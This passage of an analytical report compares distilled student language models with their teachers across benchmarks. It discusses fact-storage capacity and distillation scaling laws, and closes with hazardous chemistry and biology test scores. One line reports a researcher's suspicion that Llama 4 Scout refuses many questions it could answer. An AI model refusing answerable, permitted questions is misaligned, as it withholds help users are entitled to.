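| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

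The 32B student trails R1 by 3 to 9 points with about a twentieth of its parameters. This is less impressive when measured by the parameters used for each token, which number 37 billion for R1 and 32 billion for the student. The 70B student does no better on AIME than the 32B one, but this doesn't show that size stops mattering, because the two started from different companies' models.

For the 32B student, the share of the gap closed works out as follows.

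| Test | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | Trained on R1's traces | R1 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 0.66 |
| MATH | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 0.47 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 0.43 |

The MATH figure is shaky. With 500 problems, the student solved about 14 more than the baseline and R1 solved another 15.

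The AIME figure depends on how well the model trained without a teacher performs. If Mistral's 24B model, which scored 65.8 without a teacher, replaces DeepSeek's in the calculation, the share falls from 0.78 to 0.49. In Mistral's experiment, training on traces alone did no better on AIME than reinforcement learning alone, so the share is about zero whatever the teacher scored. Even these comparisons, the best controlled available, give shares from about zero to 0.78.

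### Gemma 3, with Gemini 2.0 Pro standing in for the teacher

For Gemma 3, outsiders have to calculate the fraction using substitutes for the baseline and the teacher. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists scores from Google's own tests for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and four Gemini models. Gemma 2 27B can serve as the baseline because it is the same size as the largest Gemma 3 model and Google pre-trained it on hard targets. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the strongest Gemini model in the comparison, can stand in for the unnamed teacher.

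| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 0.92 |
| HiddenMath (competition-style problems that Google keeps private) | 14.8 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 0.90 |
| FACTS Grounding (staying faithful to a supplied document) | 62.4 | 74.9 | 82.8 | 0.61 |
| Bird-SQL (turning questions into database queries) | 46.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 0.61 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.4 | 29.7 | 36.0 | 0.60 |
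| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 56.9 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 0.48 |
| Global MMLU-Lite (exam questions in many languages) | 68.6 | 75.1 | 86.5 | 0.36 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.3 | 42.4 | 64.7 | 0.27 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 0.02 |

Gemma 3 nearly caught up with Gemini 2.0 Pro in mathematics but barely improved at recalling facts. The two mathematics tests gave similar results, and one of them is private, so the MATH result is unlikely to come mainly from problems that had leaked into the training text.

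The choice of stand-in is a guess. Google's experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro carries the date 5 February 2025, about five weeks before Gemma 3 came out, so the finished model can hardly have supplied probabilities for 14 trillion tokens of pre-training. An earlier version might have. The Gemma 3 team did find that a larger teacher beats a smaller one when the student trains for long enough, which is a reason to prefer a large stand-in. But the pattern survives other choices:

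| Test | Share with Gemini 2.0 Flash as teacher | Share with Gemini 1.5 Pro as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| HiddenMath | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| SimpleQA | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Google describes Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks. That is fair for mathematics, where Gemma 3 scores higher, and for database queries, where both score 54.4, but not for SimpleQA, where Gemma 3 scores 10.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 24.9.

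The benchmarks fall in the same order one size down. With Gemma 2 9B as the baseline and Gemma 3 12B as the student, the student closes 0.81 of the gap to Gemini 2.0 Pro on MATH, 0.80 on HiddenMath, 0.55 on LiveCodeBench, 0.43 on MMLU-Pro, 0.34 on GPQA and 0.03 on SimpleQA. The student is a third larger than the baseline, which should favour it, but it gained only one point on SimpleQA, the test of factual recall.

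The baseline is a bigger problem than the stand-in, because Google changed much more than the pre-training target between the two generations. Gemma 3 was trained on a new mix of data with more languages and images, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and code that runs. Those rewards would be expected to improve scores on tests like MATH, which rose by 33 points. The share of 0.92 therefore covers everything Google did, and these numbers can't be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of the other changes. Gemma 2 27B also learned partly from a teacher, because the Gemma 2 team fine-tuned its models on answers written mostly by a larger model.

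The low figures are more informative than the high ones. A high share could come from any of the changes, but a share of 0.02 means that all of them together, including distillation, added less than a point to factual recall. Distillation could have added more only if it offset a loss of knowledge caused by something else in the recipe, such as the extra languages competing for the same parameters.

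Score ceilings also distort the high figures. MATH scores stop at 100, and as models approach that limit, the remaining questions are the hardest ones or have faulty answers. Gemma 3 27B gets 11.0% of MATH wrong against 8.2% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, or about a third more mistakes, so the gap looks larger in errors than in the share of 0.92. Guessing does not affect the share. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25, but correcting all three scores for lucky guesses scales the numerator and denominator equally.

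Chatbot Arena provides a check that doesn't depend on Google's tests. It shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2025 it rated Gemma 2 27B at 1220, Gemma 3 27B at 1338 (a preliminary figure) and Gemini 2.0 Pro at 1380, so Gemma 3 had closed 0.74 of the gap between Gemma 2 and Gemini. The remaining 42 points mean that voters would choose the Gemini answer over the Gemma 3 answer about 56% of the time. Most people would therefore struggle to tell the two apart in ordinary conversation, although Gemini answers over four times as many factual questions correctly.

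### Gemma 4 and Gemini 3

The benchmark tables in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compare the new models only with older Gemma models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, and the Arena table includes no Gemini models. The report also has no SimpleQA score, so the most striking row of the Gemma 3 comparison can't be updated.

Scores published for other purposes allow a rough comparison between Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later update of the Gemini 3 family that Google mentioned when it launched Gemma 4. The Gemini scores for MMMU-Pro (exam questions with images), CharXiv (questions about charts from scientific papers) and DeepSearchQA (research questions that require web searches) come second-hand from the website Lushbinary. Gemma 4's scores on CharXiv and DeepSearchQA come from Meta, which tested it as a rival to Muse Glimmer. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very difficult questions written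 by specialists.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 84.3 | Above 89.5 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| MMMU-Pro | 49.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 0.83 |
| CharXiv | Unknown | 77.7 | 80.2 | Unknown |
| DeepSearchQA | Unknown | 61.7 | 69.7 | Unknown |
| HLE | Unknown | 23.6 | 44.7 | Unknown |

The GPQA range is an inference from Fortune (2026), which reports that Muse Spark's score of 89.5 was slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's score therefore lies between 89.5 and 100, so the share must lie between 0.73 and 0.89.

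Both ends of this range are far above Gemma 3's 0.27 on the same test, but the increase isn't good evidence of better distillation, because Gemma 4 may not have had a teacher. Gemma 4 has a thinking mode and Gemma 3 does not, so the baseline model now answers straight away while the other two reason first. That alone would raise the share. Gemma 4 is also much stronger than the previous generation. Its smallest model, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, scores 37.5 on the AIME 2026 competition, while Gemma 3 27B scores 20.8. Using a baseline from the previous generation attributes all of that progress to the teacher.

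Gemma 4 is furthest behind on HLE, where it scores about half as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both HLE figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, and VentureBeat published Gemini's. Google reports a lower HLE score for Gemma 4 31B, 19.5, but its MMMU-Pro score for the model is higher than Meta's, at 76.9 compared with 73. Since two testers can differ by about four points on the same model, a gap of two or three points means little when the scores come from different sources.

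### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta published scores for Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. These scores are the only evidence of how good the teacher was, because no outsider ever had access to it.

| Test | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth | Maverick's distance from Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 74.3 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 1.7 |
| MMMU (an easier version of MMMU-Pro) | 69.4 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 2.7 |
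| GPQA Diamond | 57.2 | 69.8 | 73.7 | 3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.8 | 43.4 | 49.4 | 6.0 |

All of these figures are Meta's own. Maverick comes close to Behemoth despite having a seventeenth of its active parameters. Scout, which has as many active parameters as Maverick but about a quarter of the total, is much further behind. Meta gives no undistilled baseline, and there is no good substitute, because Llama 3, the previous generation, had a different architecture and training data, and Scout was itself Behemoth's student.

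The small distances may understate the real gaps for two reasons. Behemoth's scores come from an unfinished model, so the final teacher might have been further ahead. Also, *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recalls that critics accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into Llama 4's training data. If that happened with both Behemoth and Maverick, it would have pushed them towards the same high scores and hidden part of the real difference. Public evidence has not proven the accusation, but Maverick has since fallen far behind on independent tests. In August 2026 it scored 14 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score that Artificial Analysis computes from a range of tests, while Meta's best model scored 57.

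### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

Meta has never published a table comparing Glimmer with Muse Spark. In Glimmer's model card, Meta compares it with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, and calls it "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0. The teacher's scores come from the 1.0 launch in April and have to be collected from several sources, including Fortune and VentureBeat for GPQA, Lushbinary for charts and images, *Life After Llama* for DeepSearchQA, and *Muse Spark*, on the tracking site Codesota, for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

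| Test | Qwen3.6 27B | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark (April) | Glimmer's distance from Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 71.1 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 83.5 | 89.5 | 6.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 75 | 74 | 80.5 | 6.5 |
| CharXiv | 78.4 | 78.8 | 86.4 | 7.6 |
| HLE | 23.1 | 22.0 | 39.9 | 17.9 |

Artificial Analysis measured all three HLE scores and the GPQA scores for Glimmer and Qwen, and the other scores are self-reported. The SWE-bench difference is seven tasks out of 500, and LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that Meta averaged Glimmer's result over four runs, so the difference is best treated as a tie. Muse Spark's published Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA scores come from older versions of those tests than Glimmer's, so subtracting one model's score from the other's would be meaningless.

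Meta wrote in its launch text, as quoted by Constellation Research, that small models can "approach frontier-level performance on targeted tasks". The scores in the table support this claim for web search and code fixing, the agentic tasks Meta trained Glimmer for. On HLE, Glimmer's score is little more than half its teacher's.

On HLE, the student trails by 18 to 36 points, depending on which Muse Spark score is compared with Glimmer's 22.0. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 39.9, while Meta reported 42.8 without tools and 50.4 with them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports 58 in a mode where several copies reason in parallel. The table uses 39.9 because Artificial Analysis also tested Glimmer, though Glimmer's score covers only the questions without images and Muse Spark's may include those with images.

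The Qwen column shows what a model of Glimmer's size can do without Muse Spark. Qwen3.6 27B scores slightly higher than Glimmer on four of the six tests, so the share of the gap closed is negative on those four. On DeepSearchQA the share is 0.95. On SWE-bench Verified it is 0.87 with Gemma 4 31B as the baseline but −6 with Qwen, because Qwen is 0.2 points from the teacher and the denominator is therefore nearly zero.

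The index scores in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) give the same lesson in a single number. Glimmer scored 35 in August and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57, and the share depends almost entirely on what comes first in the subtraction:

| Baseline | Index score | Share Glimmer closed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open release | 14 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38 | −0.16 |

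The first row is the kind of baseline that gave Gemma 3 its impressive figures. The other two are stricter because they compare Glimmer with competitors' models of the same time and size, but they are not baselines without a teacher either. Alibaba has used on-policy distillation in its Qwen3 family, and Google may have distilled Gemma 4. These two rows therefore compare Glimmer, with Muse Spark as its teacher, to other small models trained by any means, and on this index Glimmer places in the middle. Distillation may still have helped Glimmer a great deal, since nobody knows how it would have scored without it.

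It is also uncertain which model was Glimmer's teacher. Muse Spark 1.2 came out five days before Glimmer, and its score comes from its highest reasoning setting, while Glimmer's comes from the second highest. Both facts probably make the gap look larger than it would be between Glimmer and its actual teacher at equivalent reasoning settings.

Artificial Analysis had access to Glimmer before its release and found more mixed results than Meta's summary suggests. Glimmer was among the best models of its size at using tools in a simulated bank, scoring 24% against 17% for Qwen3.6 27B. On GDPval-AA v2, a set of realistic office tasks, it was rated 953, below the human baseline of 1,000 and well below Qwen's 1,141. On a test of factual knowledge, it got about as many answers right as its peers, but its hallucination rate was 82% against Qwen's 49%, which means that when it didn't know the answer,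 it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Meta's own card has no such test, so it doesn't show this weakness. Gemma 4 31B did worse than Glimmer on all of these.

Human voters rate Gemma 4 31B above Glimmer, even though Glimmer does better on tasks. According to LLM Reference, Glimmer's Arena rating on 22 October was 1425, from 3,889 votes, while Gemma's was 1451 in June. The ratings come from different dates and perhaps correct for writing style differently, and a 26-point gap means that voters would prefer Gemma only about 54% of the time.

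People who run Glimmer at home will get slightly lower scores than these. Meta found that the compressed versions lose an average of 0.2% or 1.0% across 15 benchmarks, depending on size. Meta also warns in the model card that Glimmer reasons at length, and that a test that cuts it off too early will mark the unfinished answer wrong without showing an error message. Independent testers with modest hardware could therefore easily underrate the model.

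### Why the lag of open models is a different quantity

Commentators often describe open models as some number of months or points behind closed ones, but that gap does not necessarily measure what reaches the public through distillation. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models at 54 on its index and the best closed one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 60. yaroslavvb's personal web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts the same index into time by measuring how much earlier a closed model had reached each record score set by an open model. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, the widest on that chart, and has since been as short as 2.2 months.

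But this comparison is not between teachers and their students. The three leading open models in April came from Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and the leading closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The open models are also large. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, each has at least a trillion parameters, of which 32 to 49 billion are active. The lag measures how fast some companies catch up with others using their own research, data and computing power. It would shrink if the closed developers slowed down, even without distillation.

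Meta's two releases of 2026 show that the lag and the share of the gap a student closes can change separately. Glimmer, a new distilled student released in August, did not change the lag because several open models had already scored above its 35. In October, Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2, a strong model, directly rather than releasing a student. A release like that can shorten the lag by months without changing the share of the gap that any student closed.

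Distillation may still explain part of why the lag has shrunk, since a developer can train on answers collected from a competitor's service. Index scores can't show how large that part is. Estimating it would require knowing what the open models were trained on, and their developers publish little about that.

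## Why some abilities pass and others do not

Gemma 3 and Muse Glimmer came close to their developers' flagships in mathematics and web research but fell far behind on factual recall and specialist questions. Size explains much of this pattern, because a smaller network can store fewer facts. The rest depends on how well the student can imitate a much stronger teacher and on which of the teacher's abilities the training text elicits.

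### How many facts fit in a network

Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that the models could store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a test of how much information a model can memorize per parameter. A program invents people, picks their attributes at random so that the model cannot infer them from anything else it knows, and writes their biographies from templates. The attributes can combine in about 210 trillion ways, so remembering one person, not counting the name, takes about 47.6 bits (2^47.6 is about 210 trillion). After training a model on the biographies, the researchers work out how many bits it can reliably recall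 and divide by its number of parameters.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used another method and reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits. The method separates what a model remembers about its particular training data from the general patterns it has learned. It involved training hundreds of models on larger and larger datasets until the amount they remembered about the data stopped growing.

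At these rates, 27 billion parameters could hold between 54 and 97 billion bits, which is 7 to 12 gigabytes, or one to two billion invented biographies. Allen-Zhu estimates that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined. Gemma 3 27B has almost four times that capacity even at the lower rate, but it answers only 10% of the factual questions in SimpleQA.

The estimates are ceilings, and a real model falls well short of them. Its parameters also have to store grammar, many languages and skills such as programming. Web text repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once, among advertisements and errors, whereas a controlled dataset contains little except facts. Allen-Zhu found that noise in the data affects capacity, and that putting the source website's name in front of each training text raised capacity significantly because the models learned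 which sites were rich in knowledge. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to a model with 27 billion is an extrapolation.

### What real models of different sizes know

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones such as the founding year of a minor museum. Among the 93 open-weight models of known size, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. If Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer both followed this trend, the larger model, with 27 times as many parameters, would score about 23 points higher.

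Li also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Over those years, large improvements in training methods, including distillation, made small models much better at science questions but no better at storing facts.

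The scores in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* show the same thing within one family.

| Model | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.0 | 10.0 |

SimpleQA scores rise with size in every row, regardless of generation. Mathematics scores depend more on generation than on size. Gemma 3 4B scores 20 points higher than Gemma 2 27B with about a seventh of the parameters.

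For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number of active ones, which suggests that facts are spread across all the experts. This would give Llama 4 Maverick more capacity for facts than Scout, although both have 17 billion active parameters. Scout doesn't fit the trend, because its factual knowledge is about that of a typical 18-billion-parameter model despite having 109 billion parameters in total. Li suspects that Scout refuses many questions it could answer.

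Li's study is a preprint by one author at the company Pine AI, who revised it after two outside readers found that the scoring in an earlier version didn't match its description. It also counts a refusal as ignorance, so a cautious model appears to know less than it does. But the Gemma scores, which come from Google's own tests, support the same conclusion.

### The distillation scaling law

A student can also fail to learn something it has room for, because the teacher is too hard to imitate. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, all trained on English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, as Gemma 2's small models did in pre-training.

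They ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they trained six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters and distilled each into students of different sizes, on different numbers of tokens. In the second, they kept four students fixed and varied the teacher's size and how long it was trained. In the third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes.

They then fitted a formula for the student's error. Error here means cross-entropy, the average of $-\log P$ for the token that actually comes next in unseen text. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number.)

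$$L_S = L_T + G\,M$$

$$M = \left[A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\right]^{\gamma}, \qquad G = L_T^{-c_0}\left[1 + r^{1/f}\right]^{-c_1 f}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

$L_S$ is the student's error, $L_T$ the teacher's error, $N_S$ the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ the number of tokens used for distillation. $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the error the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The Greek letters and $A$, $B$, $c_0$, $c_1$, $d$ and $f$ are constants fitted to the experiments.

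The formula gives the student's error as the teacher's error plus a shortfall, $G$ times $M$, which is the amount by which the student fails to copy the teacher. $M$ shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. $G$ grows as the teacher's error falls, because a better teacher is harder to copy. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the teacher's error but raises the shortfall.

Beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. In an invented example, a teacher with an error of 2.4 produces a student with an error of 2.5, a shortfall of 0.1. A better teacher, with an error of 2.2, produces a student with an error of 2.4, so the student improves even though the shortfall grows to 0.2. When the teacher's error falls to 2.0, the shortfall grows to 0.5 and the student's error rises back to 2.5.

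Busbridge and colleagues saw the capacity gap in their experiments, and the formula matched their measurements to within about 1%. In all their pairings, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. The teacher's size and training length mattered only through their effect on its error, so a large teacher trained briefly can be as useful as a small one trained for longer. The capacity gap could also explain why Lu and Liu's half-trained 8B model taught a 1.7B student better than the finished version did.

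The point at which a stronger teacher stops helping depends on the teacher's error relative to the error the student could reach alone, not on a fixed ratio of their sizes. The best teacher gets stronger as the student gets larger, so a 27B student can use a teacher that would be too strong for a 1B student.

The law also addresses whether distillation still beats ordinary training when both get the same total computation, which Google's Gemma 2 tests left open. If a developer wants one student and has to train the teacher first, Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or has other uses, as a flagship sold to customers does. Even then, ordinary training catches up once the student has enough tokens or computation, although larger students take longer to reach that point.

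Google's practice fits this last finding poorly. It distilled both the 27B and 1B Gemma 3 models, though it trained the 27B model on about 520 tokens per parameter and the 1B model on about 2,000. Busbridge and colleagues used about 20 for their standard teachers and students. Google's teacher may have been good enough to move the crossover point, or the benefit may show up more in benchmark scores than in prediction error. The experiments behind the law stopped at 512 billion tokens, so they can't settle this.

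### The Gemma 3 teacher experiment

The Gemma 3 team tested the common finding that small models learn better from smaller teachers. It trained the same student model with a small teacher and with a large one, for different numbers of tokens, and compared the student's perplexity. The student did better with the small teacher in short training runs but with the large teacher in long ones.

The team suspects that earlier studies stopped too soon. A weaker teacher regularises the student, discouraging it from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely, and in a short run this may outweigh the benefit of a better teacher. Another explanation, based on the scaling law, is that more tokens shrink the shortfall, which leaves the student better able to follow a strong teacher. Either could be right. The team does not report the sizes of the two teachers or the number of tokens at which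 the large one overtook the small one.

The result favours using the large teacher for a developer with a flagship and a budget of trillions of tokens, but not for someone fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand examples.

### Small students of strong reasoners

Reasoning traces are the hardest material for small students to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective solutions from one teacher with short ones from another teacher of the same size, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table gives the average scores of five Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics tests.

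| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The 0.5B and 1.5B students learned more from short solutions and from the small teacher. Students of 7B and larger learned more from long solutions and from the large teacher, and the 32B student gained almost 14 points from the long ones. The 3B student reached 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones, more than it got from either kind alone.

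These training sets were small, and more data helps some models but not all. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. With 8,000 examples, even the 14B model's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 50% to 45%. It recovered with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000. A 1.5B model needed 32,000 to get slightly above its starting point. Gemma 3 1B, itself a distilled student, scored 24% before this training and only 15% after 220,000 examples.

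Luo and colleagues think small models learn the style of reasoning before the substance. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of the Qwen models' answers that contained reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. The answers also became much longer, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In a test of plain arithmetic, which needs no outside knowledge, a 7B model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens after the same training, while its accuracy dropped by 30%.

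*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) supports this account. The study trained three students with at most 1B parameters, using teachers made by blending a reasoning model with a short-answer model in different proportions. The students picked up words such as "wait" and "recheck" about as often as their teachers used them, but in 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher, the student scored lower than it had before distillation. Editing a small part of the weight changes made by distillation largely switched off this reflective habit, but no edit raised the average score above that of the original model. The training sets had at most 2,261 problems, so the students may have been in the dip that Luo and colleagues found.

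A teacher's answers can be correct and still be a poor match for the student. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compares 30 teachers across six student models and six tasks. Choosing correct answers by how easily the current student could learn from them consistently worked better than choosing them by the teacher's strength. Most of the students were 3B or 7B models, so the finding may not hold for a 30B model like Glimmer.

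DeepSeek's 1.5B student did well at mathematics, which seems to contradict these results, but DeepSeek used 800,000 examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. In experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B model also learned more from long solutions and strong teachers than the general model of the same size did. They suspect that small general models struggle partly because they have too little mathematical knowledge.

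### What the training text brings out

A teacher scoring existing text can reveal the year a bridge opened only where the year could plausibly come next, as after "the bridge opened in". Such a sentence usually does give the year, so the student could have learned it from the text alone. The teacher adds a fact mainly when the sentence continues differently, as in "the bridge opened in heavy rain", because the teacher still assigns some probability to the year. For an obscure bridge, there will be few such sentences.

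This problem also affects some facts about famous things. In Li's test, the models gave the right name for 73% of prominent institutions and places but the right founding year for only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Li concludes that each fact must itself appear often enough.

Training examples can cover skills much more easily than facts. Almost any worked algebra problem uses the same few techniques, so a modest number of problems can teach them, but learning when one bridge opened doesn't help a model learn when another did. DeepSeek's choice of examples widened this difference, because mathematics and programming made up 92% of the tokens. R1's students, whatever their size, had little chance to learn historical facts from it.

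A developer can choose which subjects the training text covers, though. Meta generated synthetic office tasks to teach Glimmer to use tools, and it could in principle have Muse Spark write about any subject in which Glimmer is weak. The student would also learn errors in the teacher's text, and it would still have to store the facts. But 54 billion bits is a lot of storage for one specialist subject, so the size limit doesn't rule out transferring any particular subject.

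### Do facts stay behind while skills pass?

Skills generally pass to the student more easily than facts, but even small students learn common facts. On the easiest of Li's seven levels of difficulty, a tenfold increase in size adds only 7 points, because most models already answer those questions correctly, while on the fourth level it adds 30. The facts that don't pass are mostly rarer ones. The experiments with reasoning traces also show that skills don't pass reliably to students below about 3B.

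Some hard skills also depend on facts. A chemist who doesn't know how a compound behaves can't work out what happens in a reaction that involves it. Missing facts may partly explain why Gemma 3 27B closed only 0.27 of the gap to Gemini 2.0 Pro on GPQA, against about 0.9 in mathematics. They can't be the whole explanation, because models of a fixed size have improved quickly on GPQA while their factual recall stood still, so better training must be able to teach much of what GPQA measures. Size is more likely to limit students on Humanity's Last Exam, which draws on specialist knowledge from many fields, though nobody has separated the effects of missing facts and missing skills there.

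More reasoning does not make up for missing facts. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode and found an average gain of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the most obscure ones, which suggests that thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored but cannot supply missing ones.

Search tools can make up for facts a student hasn't stored, such as a founding year, because small models are fairly good at using text they are given. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model stays faithful to a supplied document, Gemma 3 4B scored 70.1, close to the 27B model's 74.9, although the larger model answers two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions from memory. (The 1B model scored only 36.4.) Looking facts up may also be why Glimmer came so close to Muse Spark on DeepSearchQA, where both could search the web.

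To use a search tool well, a model has to detect when it lacks the information to answer, and small students do this poorly. On the three hardest levels of Li's test, when Google's smaller Gemma models did not give the right answer, they gave a wrong one 89–97% of the time and otherwise answered that they did not know. Glimmer showed the same weakness in Artificial Analysis's test. Such a model may do well when a task tells it to search but still answer from memory when a user asks a simple question. Search also doesn't help someone running the model on a laptop without a network connection, a use Meta advertises for Glimmer.

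## Whether hazardous knowledge and behaviour pass to the student

A developer can't recall an open-weight student, so it matters whether the student inherits dangerous abilities from its teacher. Developers worry mostly about help with weapons and computer attacks. Weapons work depends heavily on specialist knowledge, which small students store poorly, whereas hacking resembles the long coding tasks on which Muse Glimmer nearly matched its teacher. Hacking ability therefore seems more likely to pass to the student. Published tests can't confirm this, because Meta has published no hacking score for Glimmer and Google's latest reports give none for Gemma.

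### What Google tested in Gemma

Google tested the Gemma 2 models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards with multiple-choice questions. It used an internal set for all but the chemical hazards, for which it used a similar test from outside researchers. It rated the models' knowledge "low". It also ran the 27B model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and found the model much less capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

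Google repeated the CBRN questions for Gemma 3 because the new models were much better at science and mathematics, and again judged their knowledge "low". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives no scores, no cutoff for "low" and no Gemini result on the same questions, so nobody outside Google can check the rating. It is plausible, though, given that the largest Gemma 3 model correctly answers only a tenth of SimpleQA's factual questions. Google ran a "streamlined" set of evaluations and kept in-depth tests of dangerous abilities for models that might pose a heightened risk. It expected Gemma 3 to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available.

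The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* covers safety tests for child abuse material, dangerous instructions, hate speech and harassment. Google tested the models without safety filters, and they produced "minimal policy violations" at every size. These tests measure whether the released model will give a harmful answer, not whether it has the knowledge to do so. The report has no CBRN or cyber results, and Gemma 3's rating can't substitute for them because Gemma 4 31B scores twice as high as Gemma 3 27B on graduate-level science questions.

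### Muse Glimmer against its teacher

The most useful comparison is split across two Meta documents. The model card for Glimmer gives scores on six chemistry and biology tests for Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K3, a much larger open model from Moonshot AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives the teacher's scores on the same tests.

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Glimmer's distance from Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
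|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology) | 85.9 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 1.9 | 89.1 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 54.0 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 3.4 | 59.6 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 75.8 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 7.1 | 81.9 |
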